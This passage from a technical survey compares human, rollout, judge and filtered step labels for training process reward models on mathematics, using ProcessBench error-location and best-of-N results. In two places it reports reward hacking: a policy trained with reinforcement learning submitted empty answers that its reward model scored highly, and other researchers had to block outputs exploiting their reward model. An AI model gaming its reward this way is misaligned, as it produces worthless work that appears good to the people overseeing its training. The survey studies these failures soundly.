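| Generator of the test solutions | Published Math-Shepherd PRM | New PRM, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions |
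|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9% | 68.9% |

The new PRM improved on solutions from the other two generators but not on those from Llama-3.1-8B, where it should have gained most if matching the generator were the main factor. The new PRM also had a newer base model, which may explain the gains it did make.

Matching therefore seems to help in some cases, but it is not enough to make rollout labels work well, and human labels can still be useful without it. None of these experiments had people label the new generator's solutions, so we can't tell how much PRM800K lost by using GPT-4's solutions. Ma and colleagues used PRMs trained on PRM800K and on Math-Shepherd's data to choose among solutions by four newer generators, so neither dataset matched the test. The PRM trained on PRM800K scored 0.1 to 0.9 points higher on average,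 but it also had the advantage of a base model specialised in mathematics.

### A test that suits rollout labels

Zhang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison in early 2025. They trained every PRM from the same Qwen mathematics model and had each PRM choose among the same eight solutions that model had written for each problem. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Selection method | Training examples | Accuracy |
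|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | – | 66.2% |
| PRM, rollout labels on Qwen models' solutions | 860,000 | 65.9% |
| PRM, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% |
| PRM, Math-Shepherd's rollout labels | 440,000 | 64.3% |

The new rollout labels beat the human ones by one point, and the human ones beat Math-Shepherd's by 0.6 points. One would expect this order if both the amount of data and the match with the generator matter, but the differences are small and no PRM did better than majority voting.

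Best-of-N also favours rollout labels because it measures only whether the selected solution ended in the right answer, which is what a rollout label predicts. A PRM trained on human labels can score lower for correctly rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

However, the usual ways of combining step scores can put rollout labels at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores in this comparison, which makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct. Using only the last step's score improved the answers chosen by PRMs trained on rollout labels and worsened those chosen by PRMs trained on human or judge labels. The last score from a rollout-trained PRM already estimates whether the whole solution will succeed.

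The PaLM 2 researchers also got their best results by using only the PRM's score for the last step. They noted that this amounts to using the PRM as an ORM, yet it still beat an ORM trained in the ordinary way. They suggested that learning from step labels had given the model a better understanding of solutions. Rollout labels may therefore train a model to choose answers well without teaching it to find mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues had the same PRMs locate the first wrong step, the one trained on PRM800K did much better.

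## Why did human labels win when models had to locate the error?

The reversal came in December 2024 with ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues found that the published PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels had an average first-error F1 of only 31.5. A Qwen mathematics model that they fine-tuned on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. In January 2025, a follow-up by largely the same team compared several label sources on a single base model. The PRM trained on human labels did best again, with the least training data.

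Both results show that models trained on PRM800K located errors much better than models trained on the rollout datasets of the time. It is less certain how much of this advantage came from human judgment, because PRM800K's problems and solutions also differed from those in the rollout datasets, and OpenAI chose many of the solutions deliberately.

### The ProcessBench results

The table shows first-error F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench, with the easiest problems first. The RLHFlow models roughly follow Math-Shepherd's method.

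| Source of the problems | Math-Shepherd | RLHFlow (Mistral) | RLHFlow (Deepseek) | Skywork (7B) | Qwen model trained on PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.9 | 50.4 | 38.8 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 29.5 | 33.4 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.8 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 22.9 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 23.8 | 15.8 | 16.9 | 21.0 | 44.3 |
| Average | 31.5 | 28.4 | 26.6 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

Every PRM scored lower on harder problems, but the score of the one trained on human labels fell the least. Skywork's PRM scored slightly higher than that model on grade-school problems but less than half as high on Omni-MATH.

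PRMs trained on human labels outperformed PRMs trained on other data, but they did not outperform OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, which scored 87.9 when Zheng and colleagues simply prompted it to find the first error.

Zheng's team objected to rollout labels for two reasons. The labels depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations, so they may not apply well to steps written by other models. Models also reach right answers through wrong steps, especially on hard problems, so a successful continuation is poor evidence that the reasoning was sound.

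### Four datasets, one base model

Some of the differences between the published PRMs could have come from their different base models. Zhang and colleagues removed that possibility by training four PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two learned from the same 860,000 solutions by Qwen models, one with rollout labels and the other with judge labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A third learned from Math-Shepherd's data and the fourth from PRM800K. The last column gives each PRM's average accuracy in choosing among eight solutions. Majority voting scored 66.2% on the same task.

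| Training labels | Examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollout (Qwen solutions) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge (same Qwen solutions) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

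The Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data scored 28.9, no better than the published PRM's 31.5, so an outdated base model doesn't explain that PRM's poor result.

Training on the new rollout labels gave the best score on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, but less than half the score from human labels on OlympiadBench. The judge labels were for the same solutions as the rollout labels. Training on the rollout labels gave a score 13 points higher than training on the judge labels on GSM8K and 20 points lower on OlympiadBench, so neither the choice of problems nor the style of the solutions can explain the reversal.

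The two accuracies behind the F1 scores show what went wrong. These are the approximate numbers of solutions for OlympiadBench, which has 661 flawed solutions and 339 sound ones:

| Training labels | Errors located, out of 661 | False alarms, out of 339 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout (Math-Shepherd) | 49 | 21 |
| Rollout (Qwen solutions) | 84 | 199 |
| Judge (same Qwen solutions) | 163 | 10 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 236 | 43 |

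The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted almost everything. The one trained on the larger rollout dataset wrongly flagged more than half of the sound solutions and located only about an eighth of the errors. The judge-trained PRM rarely flagged a sound solution and located about twice as many errors. The human-trained PRM raised more false alarms than the judge-trained one but located many more errors.

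### Correctness and the chance of success

Rollout labels measure how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts this likelihood a value model, and they argue that training a PRM on rollout labels largely turns it into a value model.

On easy problems, the two quantities are nearly equal. Suppose a completer reaches the right answer 90% of the time after a correct step but only 5% of the time after the first wrong one. With eight continuations, a correct step almost always gets a hard label of 1. The wrong step gets a 0 with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. If three correct steps come before the error, the labels locate the first error correctly about 66% of the time.

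Now suppose the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds 10% of the time after a correct step and 2% after the wrong one. The wrong step gets a 0 more often, with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%. But each correct step now has only a 57% chance of getting a 1. The chance of placing the first error correctly falls to

0.57³ × 0.85 ≈ 16%.

In most of the other cases, the label marks a correct step as the error. A PRM trained on many such labels would learn to mark sound reasoning on hard problems as wrong, which fits the 199 false alarms in the table. This example illustrates the mechanism but does not measure it, because the figures are invented and a completer's chances usually improve as it nears the answer.

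Two obvious fixes did not help. With this dataset, Zhang and colleagues got an average F1 of 40.2 with both soft and hard labels. On a larger set of 3 million examples, they required more of the eight continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct, but the resulting PRMs got worse at both ProcessBench and best-of-8 as this threshold rose. A higher threshold rejects more of the wrong steps that the completer recovered from, but it also rejects more correct steps in hard problems.

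A stronger completer doesn't fully solve the problem either. In an example from *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a solution to a problem about two perfect squares that differ by 133 wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues with 13 and 10 and gets the wrong answer. A strong one rejects these factors because they don't give whole numbers, finds the real factor pairs and reaches the right answer, 205. The false factorisation therefore gets the label "wrong" with the weak completer and "correct" with the strong one.

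Value models are still useful for search, where it may matter more which partial solution is likely to succeed than whether every line is correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tested reward models built on Qwen3-4B with beam search, which repeatedly extends several partial solutions and keeps the ones the reward model scores highest. On the 500 held-out MATH problems, search found the right answer 73–75% of the time when guided by a model trained only on final answers, compared with 60–62% for a PRM trained on human step labels.

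### Why best-of-8 gave a different order

In the Qwen team's comparison, the 860,000 rollout labels ranked first on best-of-8, followed by the judge labels and then PRM800K. Math-Shepherd's data came last on both best-of-8 and the error-location test, so one ranking is not a complete reversal of the other.

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by pointing to solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. In ProcessBench, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers, 18.8% of those from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. The rate rose with difficulty for all the generators, and none had a notably higher rate than the others. Best-of-8 counts these solutions as successes, but a good PRM should give them low scores.

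A perfect PRM would lose very little this way. If at least one of the eight solutions is sound throughout, it picks a sound one, which has the right answer. It can lose only when every right answer among the eight comes from flawed reasoning. A real PRM can lose more often, because it may detect the error in a solution with the right answer, miss the error in one with a wrong answer, and score the wrong one higher.

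PRMs trained on rollout labels rarely face that problem, because they accept most flawed solutions with right answers. Of the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench, the Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in about 19, and the one trained on PRM800K did so in about 174. The table shows the rates by difficulty.

| Source of the problems | Solutions | Located, Math-Shepherd's labels | Located, PRM800K |
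|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| MATH | 94 | 9.6% | 50.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 | 4.3% | 31.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 | 1.2% | 28.2% |

The human-trained PRM missed about two thirds of these errors but still found nine times as many as the other PRM, even though PRM800K contains relatively few examples of this kind. The PRMs trained on the Qwen team's own rollout labels, on its judge labels and on PRM800K ranked in the reverse of their best-of-8 order on these solutions.

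Four published PRMs often gave their lowest score to the final step, which suggests that they mainly check answers. This is reasonable for a value model, because a failing solution has fewer chances to recover as it nears its end, and the rollout label at the last step depends only on whether the answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary 72-billion-parameter Qwen ORM to score every partial solution as if it were complete. Its average first-error F1 was 38.9, close to the 40.1 from rollout labels on 860,000 solutions. In best-of-8 it reached 68.9%, ahead of all four PRMs tested. The ORM was ten times their size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label type, but it shows that a model can be very good at choosing answers and poor at locating errors.

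However, the best-of-8 results only partly support the team's explanation. If human-trained PRMs lose because they reject flawed solutions with right answers, they should lose most on hard problems, where such solutions are common. But on OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on PRM800K scored slightly higher than the one trained on the new rollout labels, 44.0% against 43.6%. More than two thirds of the rollout-trained PRM's one-point average lead came from Minerva Math, where it scored 41.9% against 37.1%.

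The order also depends on how the tester combines the step scores. The comparison above multiplied them. The same PRMs trained on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's data give these best-of-8 averages under three rules:

| Solution score | PRM800K | Math-Shepherd's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| Lowest step score | 65.6% | 64.9% |
| Last step score | 64.7% | 65.4% |

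Human labels won under two of the rules and lost under the third. When a larger Qwen model wrote the eight solutions, the two PRMs were nearly tied, at 69.4% and 69.5%. With 64 solutions per problem on a different set of benchmarks, PRM800K led by 55.2% to 54.9%. Another test in *R-PRM* (2025) used solutions by a general-purpose Qwen model. The PRM trained on PRM800K scored 47.7% and the published Math-Shepherd PRM scored 42.3%, although those two have different base models. Majority voting did slightly better than the PRM trained on human labels in all of these tests.

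These results fit a simpler explanation, that best-of-8 with a strong generator barely distinguishes between PRMs. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) compared ten reward models on three mathematics benchmarks and found best-of-8 averages between 60.0% and 60.8%. The ten included RLHFlow's Deepseek-based PRM, which scores 26.6 on ProcessBench, and a PRM from the Qwen team that scores 73.5. These two differ by 47 points in locating errors but only 0.6 points in choosing answers. Small changes in how PRMs rank on best-of-8 therefore need no special explanation.

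### Did human judgment cause the gap?

The solutions in PRM800K differ from those in the rollout-labelled dataset, so the 16-point lead of human labels over rollout labels could partly come from differences other than the labels. But several of these differences should have helped the rollout labels.

The rollout dataset had more than three times as many examples as the human-labelled PRM800K. Its problems came from a collection of about 500,000, whereas PRM800K covers only MATH. Its solutions were also closer to those in the test, ProcessBench, because Qwen models wrote all of its solutions and more than two thirds of ProcessBench's, while GPT-4 wrote PRM800K's. The human-labelled PRM nevertheless had its largest leads on Olympiad-level problems, which were harder than most of its training problems.

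PRM800K had the advantage of carefully selected solutions. Lightman and colleagues estimated that random solutions need about 2.6 times as many labels as the convincing wrong-answer solutions OpenAI chose. If that ratio applied here, the rollout dataset's greater size would roughly make up for its less careful selection. But the estimate came from best-of-N, and selection could matter more for locating errors. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) reports that a PRM trained on 40,000 machine-labelled examples, chosen because a model was uncertain about them, did better on ProcessBench than PRMs trained on 200,000 to 500,000 machine-labelled examples.

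The test may favour human labels, because people also labelled ProcessBench. The human-labelled training set and ProcessBench had different annotators and rules, but both projects asked people to find the first mistake, and people may share ideas about what counts as one. A PRM trained on human labels could learn those ideas along with the mathematics. This can't explain the whole pattern, because neither the judge-trained PRM nor the rollout-trained one learned from human step labels, yet the judge-trained one scored 20 points higher on OlympiadBench.

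The comparison may also be unfair because it uses one threshold for calling a step wrong, regardless of the problem's difficulty. A score of 0.3 from a value model might mean that the step is wrong, or only that the problem is hard. Zheng and colleagues checked this for the two Skywork PRMs by choosing the best threshold for each part of ProcessBench separately. The larger model's F1 rose from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH, but it remained far behind the human-labelled PRM, whose threshold was not tuned separately for each part.

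*Athena* compared the two kinds of label more directly, by applying both to the same steps. It made hard rollout labels for solutions to 50 problems from PRM800K, using eight continuations per step, and checked them against OpenAI's human labels. The labels matched on 78.2% of steps with a weak completer, Mistral-7B, and on 83.4% with a strong one, Qwen2.5-72B. On steps where the two completers agreed, their label matched the human one 94.1% of the time.

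These rates are less impressive than they appear, because about 73% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, according to Lightman and colleagues. If the sample was typical, a program that accepted every step would match the human labels about 73% of the time, and the weak completer did only about five points better. This is good evidence that rollout labels and human labels disagree about a substantial share of steps even when everything else is the same. It doesn't show how much of the F1 gap those disagreements cause, because nobody in these studies trained one PRM on each kind of label for the same PRM800K solutions and tested both on ProcessBench.

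### Other base models

The advantage of human labels isn't peculiar to one Qwen model. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, trained a much smaller mathematics model, Qwen2-Math-1.5B, on the two public datasets. Its first-error F1 followed the same pattern:

| Source of the problems | PRM800K | Math-Shepherd's labels |
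|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.0 | 48.9 |
| MATH | 55.3 | 34.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 34.2 | 9.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 41.0 | 13.7 |
| Average | 41.1 | 26.6 |

Rollout labels again did better on grade-school problems, but their performance fell sharply on Olympiad-level ones. The training problems may explain part of this, because Math-Shepherd's data includes GSM8K and PRM800K does not.

This time, the PRM trained on human labels also did better at best-of-N selection. Choosing among 128 solutions per MATH problem written by Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the PRM trained on PRM800K picked a right answer for 56.2% of problems, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels did so for 48.8%. With solutions from the smallest Gemma 2 model, the figures were 35.8% and 34.6%. Neither generator had been used to build either dataset.

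*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* lists a PRM built on the older Llemma-7B model and trained on PRM800K. Its average F1 was 38.4, higher than the published Math-Shepherd PRM's but far below the 56.5 that the Qwen model reached when trained on the same human-labelled dataset. The base model can therefore matter as much as the source of the labels, which makes comparisons between published PRMs hard to interpret.

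*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reported a closer parallel to the Qwen results. It trained one Qwen3-4B model on a fifth of PRM800K and another on final-answer labels from a separate dataset, where every step in a solution got the label of its final answer. Like rollout labels, these reward reaching the right answer rather than taking correct steps. The PRM trained on human labels scored higher on ProcessBench (56.6 against 37.6) but lower in best-of-N (69.1% against 73.9%).

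More than half of that best-of-N gap came from one of the six generators, a Qwen model trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On its solutions, the human-labelled PRM chose a right answer 46.0% of the time, worse than taking a single solution at random (51.6%). PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so they contain few examples of a model correcting itself. A PRM trained on them may give a low score to a solution that makes a mistake and then fixes it. The tests also used only the last step's score, which suits a model trained on final answers.

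A further experiment in that work complicates the case for human labels. The researchers designed a PRM that keeps a running estimate of whether the solution is still sound. At each step, the model predicts the chance that the step introduces an error and the chance that it repairs an earlier one. This PRM reached an F1 of 58.3 when trained on human step labels alone and 56.2 when trained on final-answer labels alone. The gap was about two points, compared with 19 for ordinary models.

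This suggests that much of the disadvantage of answer-based labels comes from how a model learns from them. The ordinary model is trained to treat every step of a failed solution as bad, including the correct ones before the error. The new design lets the model locate the error itself. However, the final-answer labels came from a dataset that its makers had filtered with a strong reward model, and the two conditions used different solutions. Training on both kinds of label gave 65.8, so the human labels still added something the final answers did not.

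Gadetsky and colleagues question whether locating errors matters so much. They trained two PRMs from the same Qwen model on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels, and the other from the base model's own estimates of where each solution first went wrong. In best-of-8, the two were level at 60.0% and 60.1%. They report an average F1 of about 48 on ProcessBench for the PRM trained without human labels but no score for the human-labelled one, so the comparison is little help in judging which was better at finding mistakes.

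They also used both PRMs as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to exploit a PRM's weaknesses. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from the human-labelled PRM, training collapsed within 50 rounds, but it ran to the end with the unlabelled PRM. In another run, a model trained on the human-labelled PRM's rewards learned to submit empty or nearly empty answers, which the PRM scored highly. PRM800K consists of real attempts at solutions, so its labellers had no empty answers to mark as wrong.

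## Can filtered labels or model judgments match human labels?

On ProcessBench, training on filtered machine labels has produced better results than training on PRM800K's human labels. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model reached a first-error F1 of 56.5 with the human labels and 73.5 with the machine labels. The higher score relied on a large judge model, reference answers and more than five times as much data. Models trained on rollout labels cleaned up without a large judge do about as well on average as those trained on PRM800K, but worse on Olympiad-level problems. Judge labels can also work without reference answers, but models trained on them then learn the judge's mistakes.

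### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Rollout labels and judge labels go wrong in different ways. A completer may repair a mistake and make a wrong step look right, while a judge may overlook the mistake. Zhang and colleagues combined the two in a method they call consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge put the first error at the same step. In the pen-and-notebook problem, the rollouts put the error at step 3 and an attentive judge puts it at step 2, so the filter discards the solution without determining which label is right.

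A hypothetical example shows why this can work. A ten-step solution has eleven possible labels, one for each step and one for "no error". Suppose the two methods each pick the right label 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the ten wrong labels. They then agree on the right label for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of solutions, and on the same wrong label for 0.4 × 0.4 / 10 = 1.6%. The filter keeps 37.6% of the solutions, and about 96% of those have the right label.

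On real mistakes, rollout labels often place the error just after its true location, and judges often report no error. Both methods can also accept a flawed solution that reaches the right answer. When both do, they agree, so the false label stays in the data.

The Qwen team first tried the filter on its 860,000 solutions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and kept about 40% of them. A PRM trained on these located errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, but about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. The judge-trained PRM had scored 46.5 in the team's comparison of label sources, so at this scale filtering reduced the amount of training data needed but still left the PRM about ten points below one trained on PRM800K.

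The team then applied the filter to 3 million examples and kept 1.5 million. It released two PRMs trained on data filtered this way, which scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The 7-billion-parameter PRM started from the same base model as the PRM trained on PRM800K. It is unclear how much of the jump from about 46 to 73.5 came from the extra data.

The released PRM's lead comes almost entirely from finding more errors. On OlympiadBench, the 7-billion-parameter version located 55.7% of them, compared with 35.7% for the human-trained PRM, and it accepted nearly the same share of sound solutions (85.5% and 87.3%). It also located the error in about 290 of the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step, compared with about 174 for the human-trained PRM. This is surprising because the method relies partly on rollouts, which tend to mark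 such solutions as correct. Presumably the judge found errors in many such solutions in the training data, and the filter then removed them instead of labelling them correct.

In best-of-8, the released PRM averaged 67.6%, compared with 66.2% for majority voting and 64.9% for the PRM trained on human labels. It beat majority voting on all seven benchmarks, which none of the team's earlier PRMs had done.

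The 7-billion-parameter PRM also did better than the model that judged its training data, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scores only 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted to find the first error. The rollout labels depend on the reference answer, so keeping only the examples where the judge agrees with them can remove some of the judge's mistakes from the training data.

Training on the filtered dataset produced a model that was far better at finding errors than training on the human-labelled PRM800K did. But the filtered dataset was also larger, more varied and closer to the test solutions, so these results don't show that filtered labels are more accurate than human ones.

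### Hard and soft labels after filtering

Before filtering, PRMs trained on all 3 million examples performed about equally well with hard or soft rollout labels. After filtering, those trained on hard labels were much better, both at locating errors and in best-of-8 selection.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference. Once the judge has confirmed where the first error is, giving a correct step a soft label of 0.5 only makes correct steps harder to tell from wrong ones.

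OmegaPRM had found the opposite, but no judge had filtered its labels. Both results can be true if soft labels help mainly when the hard labels are unchecked. SCAN also has no judge, and it fits this explanation because it uses soft labels only near the suspected error.

### Modelling the noise

Ding and colleagues began SCAN by measuring where rollout labels go wrong. They ran four completers on ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions, with eight continuations per step, and compared the resulting labels with the experts' labels. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from the beginning. The share of successful attempts, which they call self-confidence, shows how hard the problem is for that completer.

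Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on problems the completer could rarely solve. Which problems got late labels depended more on the model. The stronger Qwen completer produced them mainly on problems it usually solved, where it could recover from a mistake, while a Llama completer produced them at all levels of difficulty. Labels were most often right on problems that were easy for the completer, but even there they tended to place the error slightly late, and large misses were less common than small ones.

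SCAN uses these patterns in three ways. It trains only on problems that the completer usually solves. For solutions with right answers, it skips the rollouts and labels every step correct. For solutions with wrong answers, it uses soft labels for the first step where all continuations fail and for the two steps before it, since the true error is probably nearby. Earlier steps keep their hard labels. The soft label is

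min(share of continuations that succeed / self-confidence, 1).

Suppose a completer solves the pen-and-notebook problem 90% of the time. The rollouts place the error at step 3, so step 2, where two of eight continuations succeeded, is labelled 0.25 / 0.9 = 0.28 instead of 1. The correct first step, where all eight succeeded, is still labelled 1. Dividing by the completer's solve rate, or self-confidence, prevents every step of a problem from getting a low label just because the completer rarely solves that problem. It also makes labels from different completers easier to combine.

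The first SCAN dataset had 101,000 examples from MATH problems. A Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters wrote both the solutions and the continuations. Training the usual 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this dataset gave an F1 of 56.8, almost the same as PRM800K's 56.5. Adding 97,000 examples made with two other models raised the score to 59.1.

The abstract describes this as an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the untrained Qwen model prompted to act as a critic, not of a PRM trained on uncleaned rollout labels. In the same paper, PRMs trained on uncleaned labels soon overfitted the false ones, so the cleaning helped, but by less than 39.2 points.

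### Removing lucky recoveries

In January 2026, Xie and colleagues took a different approach, using a language model to check whether each continuation that reached the right answer had done so by explicitly correcting the step under test. If it had, they counted it as a failure. In the pen-and-notebook problem, both successful continuations from step 2 had changed 15 to 10, so the share of successes would fall from two in eight to none, and the label would correctly mark the error at step 2.

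Spotting a correction is easier than checking mathematics, and a small judge was good enough. On a sample of PRM800K, ordinary hard labels matched the human labels on 61–67% of steps across seven generators. Labels made with a 7-billion-parameter judge matched on 67–69%, and a judge twice that size was not consistently better.

The correction can't fix the labels of correct steps that look wrong because every continuation failed. To handle these, the researchers trained a PRM, used it to score every step, and replaced a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differed by more than a set amount. They then retrained on the revised labels and repeated the process.

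A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model trained on 128,000 solutions reached an average F1 of 30.4 with ordinary rollout labels, 44.3 after removing the lucky recoveries and 57.4 after the repeated relabelling.

It is less clear why the relabelling worked. The researchers argue that few false labels remain after the first stage, so a strong disagreement is more likely to mean a bad label than a mistake by the PRM. But in their own check, around 30% of the corrected labels still differed from the human ones. A PRM that revises its own labels could also reinforce its mistakes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tests a related method, which adds a PRM's most confident predictions to its training labels. Average best-of-N accuracy was 66.1% with this method and 69.1% with human step labels alone, although results improved in beam search and reinforcement learning.

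### Doing without rollouts

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes the least compute of these methods and uses no rollouts. It discards the step labels in the Math-Shepherd data and marks every step correct if the final answer is right and wrong if it is not. Many of these labels are obviously false. For example, the step "4 × 3 = 12" in the pen-and-notebook solution would be marked wrong.

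To cope with this, FreePRM predicts three probabilities for each step: right, wrong and unsure. For a step labelled wrong, training pushes the sum of "wrong" and "unsure" towards 1, so the model can assign some of the probability to "unsure". A model could meet this target by always answering "unsure", so training randomly leaves "unsure" out of the sum. The last step has no "unsure" option and counts more in training, because the final answer is better evidence about the last step than about earlier ones.

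FreePRM scored 53.0, while the Qwen team's PRM, built on the same base model and trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, scored 28.9. Crude labels with an allowance for error therefore did much better than labels that took more computation to produce but were treated as correct. In tests with a fifth of the data, FreePRM scored 28.5 with neither safeguard, 34.3 with only the random omission, and 49.1 with both the random omission and the extra weight on the last step.

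A gap of three or four points between FreePRM and PRM800K may not mean much, because FreePRM's own score once fell by about seven points when data was added. It scored 49.1 with 20% of the data, 41.7 with 40% and 53.0 with all of it.

### The remaining gap on hard problems

The table compares these methods by the difficulty of the problems. All five PRMs use Qwen mathematics models with 7 billion parameters.

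| Source of the problems | PRM800K (human labels) | SCAN | Noise-aware training | FreePRM | Released Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.2 | 80.9 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 82.4 |
| MATH | 62.6 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 58.8 | 77.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 50.7 | 45.9 | 44.1 | 39.0 | 67.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 44.3 | 44.2 | 42.8 | 40.1 | 66.3 |
| Average | 56.5 | 59.1 | 57.4 | 53.0 | 73.5 |

SCAN and noise-aware training beat PRM800K on average because of their large leads on grade-school problems. On OlympiadBench both are still behind. The reason is false alarms:

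| Training labels | OlympiadBench errors located | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| SCAN | 44.2% | 52.2% |
| Noise-aware training | 35.8% | 39.5% |
| FreePRM | 27.4% | 32.2% |
| Released Qwen PRM | 55.7% | 14.5% |

Noise-aware training located almost exactly the same share of errors as PRM800K but wrongly flagged three times as many sound solutions. SCAN located more errors but wrongly flagged over half of the sound solutions. This over-flagging is a milder form of the weakness seen earlier with rollout labels. SCAN avoids misleading labels on hard problems mostly by leaving those problems out, so its PRM sees few examples of sound reasoning on them.

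Only the released Qwen PRM avoids the problem, and it is the only one of the four machine-labelled PRMs that had a large judge check each step. That suggests the judge matters most on hard problems, but the Qwen PRM was also trained on far more data and a wider range of problems. Training a PRM on SCAN's solutions, with the judge checking each step, would separate the judge's effect from that of the data.

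### Judging without a reference answer

A model judge can label solutions to problems without known answers, which rollouts and final-answer labels cannot do. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B check about 64,000 solutions to 8,000 mathematics problems without showing it the answers. It checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. They then used one of the written checks that matched the vote on every step as a training example.

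The student was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, which learned to write out its verdicts instead of producing scores. Earlier in 2025, as the researchers note, ThinkPRM had shown that PRMs that reason at length before judging can match or beat scoring PRMs trained on many more step labels. ScalePRM came in versions with and without written reasons:

| How the judge made the labels | F1, verdicts only | F1, verdicts with reasons |
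|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Judge given the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The best score is 11 points higher than that of the PRM trained on PRM800K. However, that PRM had half as many parameters and a different base model, and Rahman and colleagues did not train their own model on the human labels.

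They also conclude that voting works better than giving the judge the reference answer. They argue that a judge given the answer marks flawed steps correct when the final answer is right, and sound steps wrong when it is not. That may happen, but the table doesn't show that reference answers do harm. The judge with the answer appears to have checked each solution only once, and compared with a single check without the answer, F1 rose from 63.9 to 66.4. A test that gave the judge both the answer and 16 attempts would show whether the two methods work together.

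The researchers labelled 788 steps without seeing the judge's verdicts. A single check by the judge matched their labels on 76% of the steps, and a majority vote of 16 checks matched on 89%. If the checks had made independent mistakes, the majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the judge tends to repeat the same mistakes, which adding more votes would not fix, although some disagreements may be the researchers' own errors.

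The judge can be the same model as its student. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the solutions, checked them and then learned from the checks, F1 was 61.8 with one check and 65.1 with voting over repeated checks. Some of the gain therefore comes from repeated checking, not only from copying a better model.

ScalePRM's labels were also useful in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.9% on six benchmarks when it was rewarded for correct final answers, and 47.4% when its rewards came from the PRM that gives reasons. Rewards from the PRM that gives only verdicts led to 44.1%, although that PRM was slightly better at locating errors. The researchers also had to guard against solutions that exploited the PRM. For instance, they allowed only one final answer, with nothing after it.

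### Using a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues removed the judge's written verdict too. They put a plus sign after each correct step and a minus sign after the first wrong one, and read off how likely the language model thinks each sign is. Suppose that in the pen-and-notebook problem the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.95, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.80 after the four steps. The score for a first error at step 2 is then

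0.95 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.57,

compared with 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.21 for no error at all. Step 2 is the most plausible place for the error.

On its own, this is only another way of asking a judge. The researchers improved it by putting many marked solutions in one prompt, so that the model could use the earlier ones as examples when judging the later ones. They then trained a PRM to choose error positions that scored well together. They had to correct for the fact that the score could become very high if every solution was marked as having its error at the same step, even if those marks were wrong.

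Training raised Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's average F1 to about 48, from about 37 when the model judged each solution separately. The gains were largest on the Olympiad-level problem sets, at 13 points each. The trained model's F1 is still well below that of ScalePRM, which started from the same model but used a larger judge in its main experiments.

### Prompted models as evaluators

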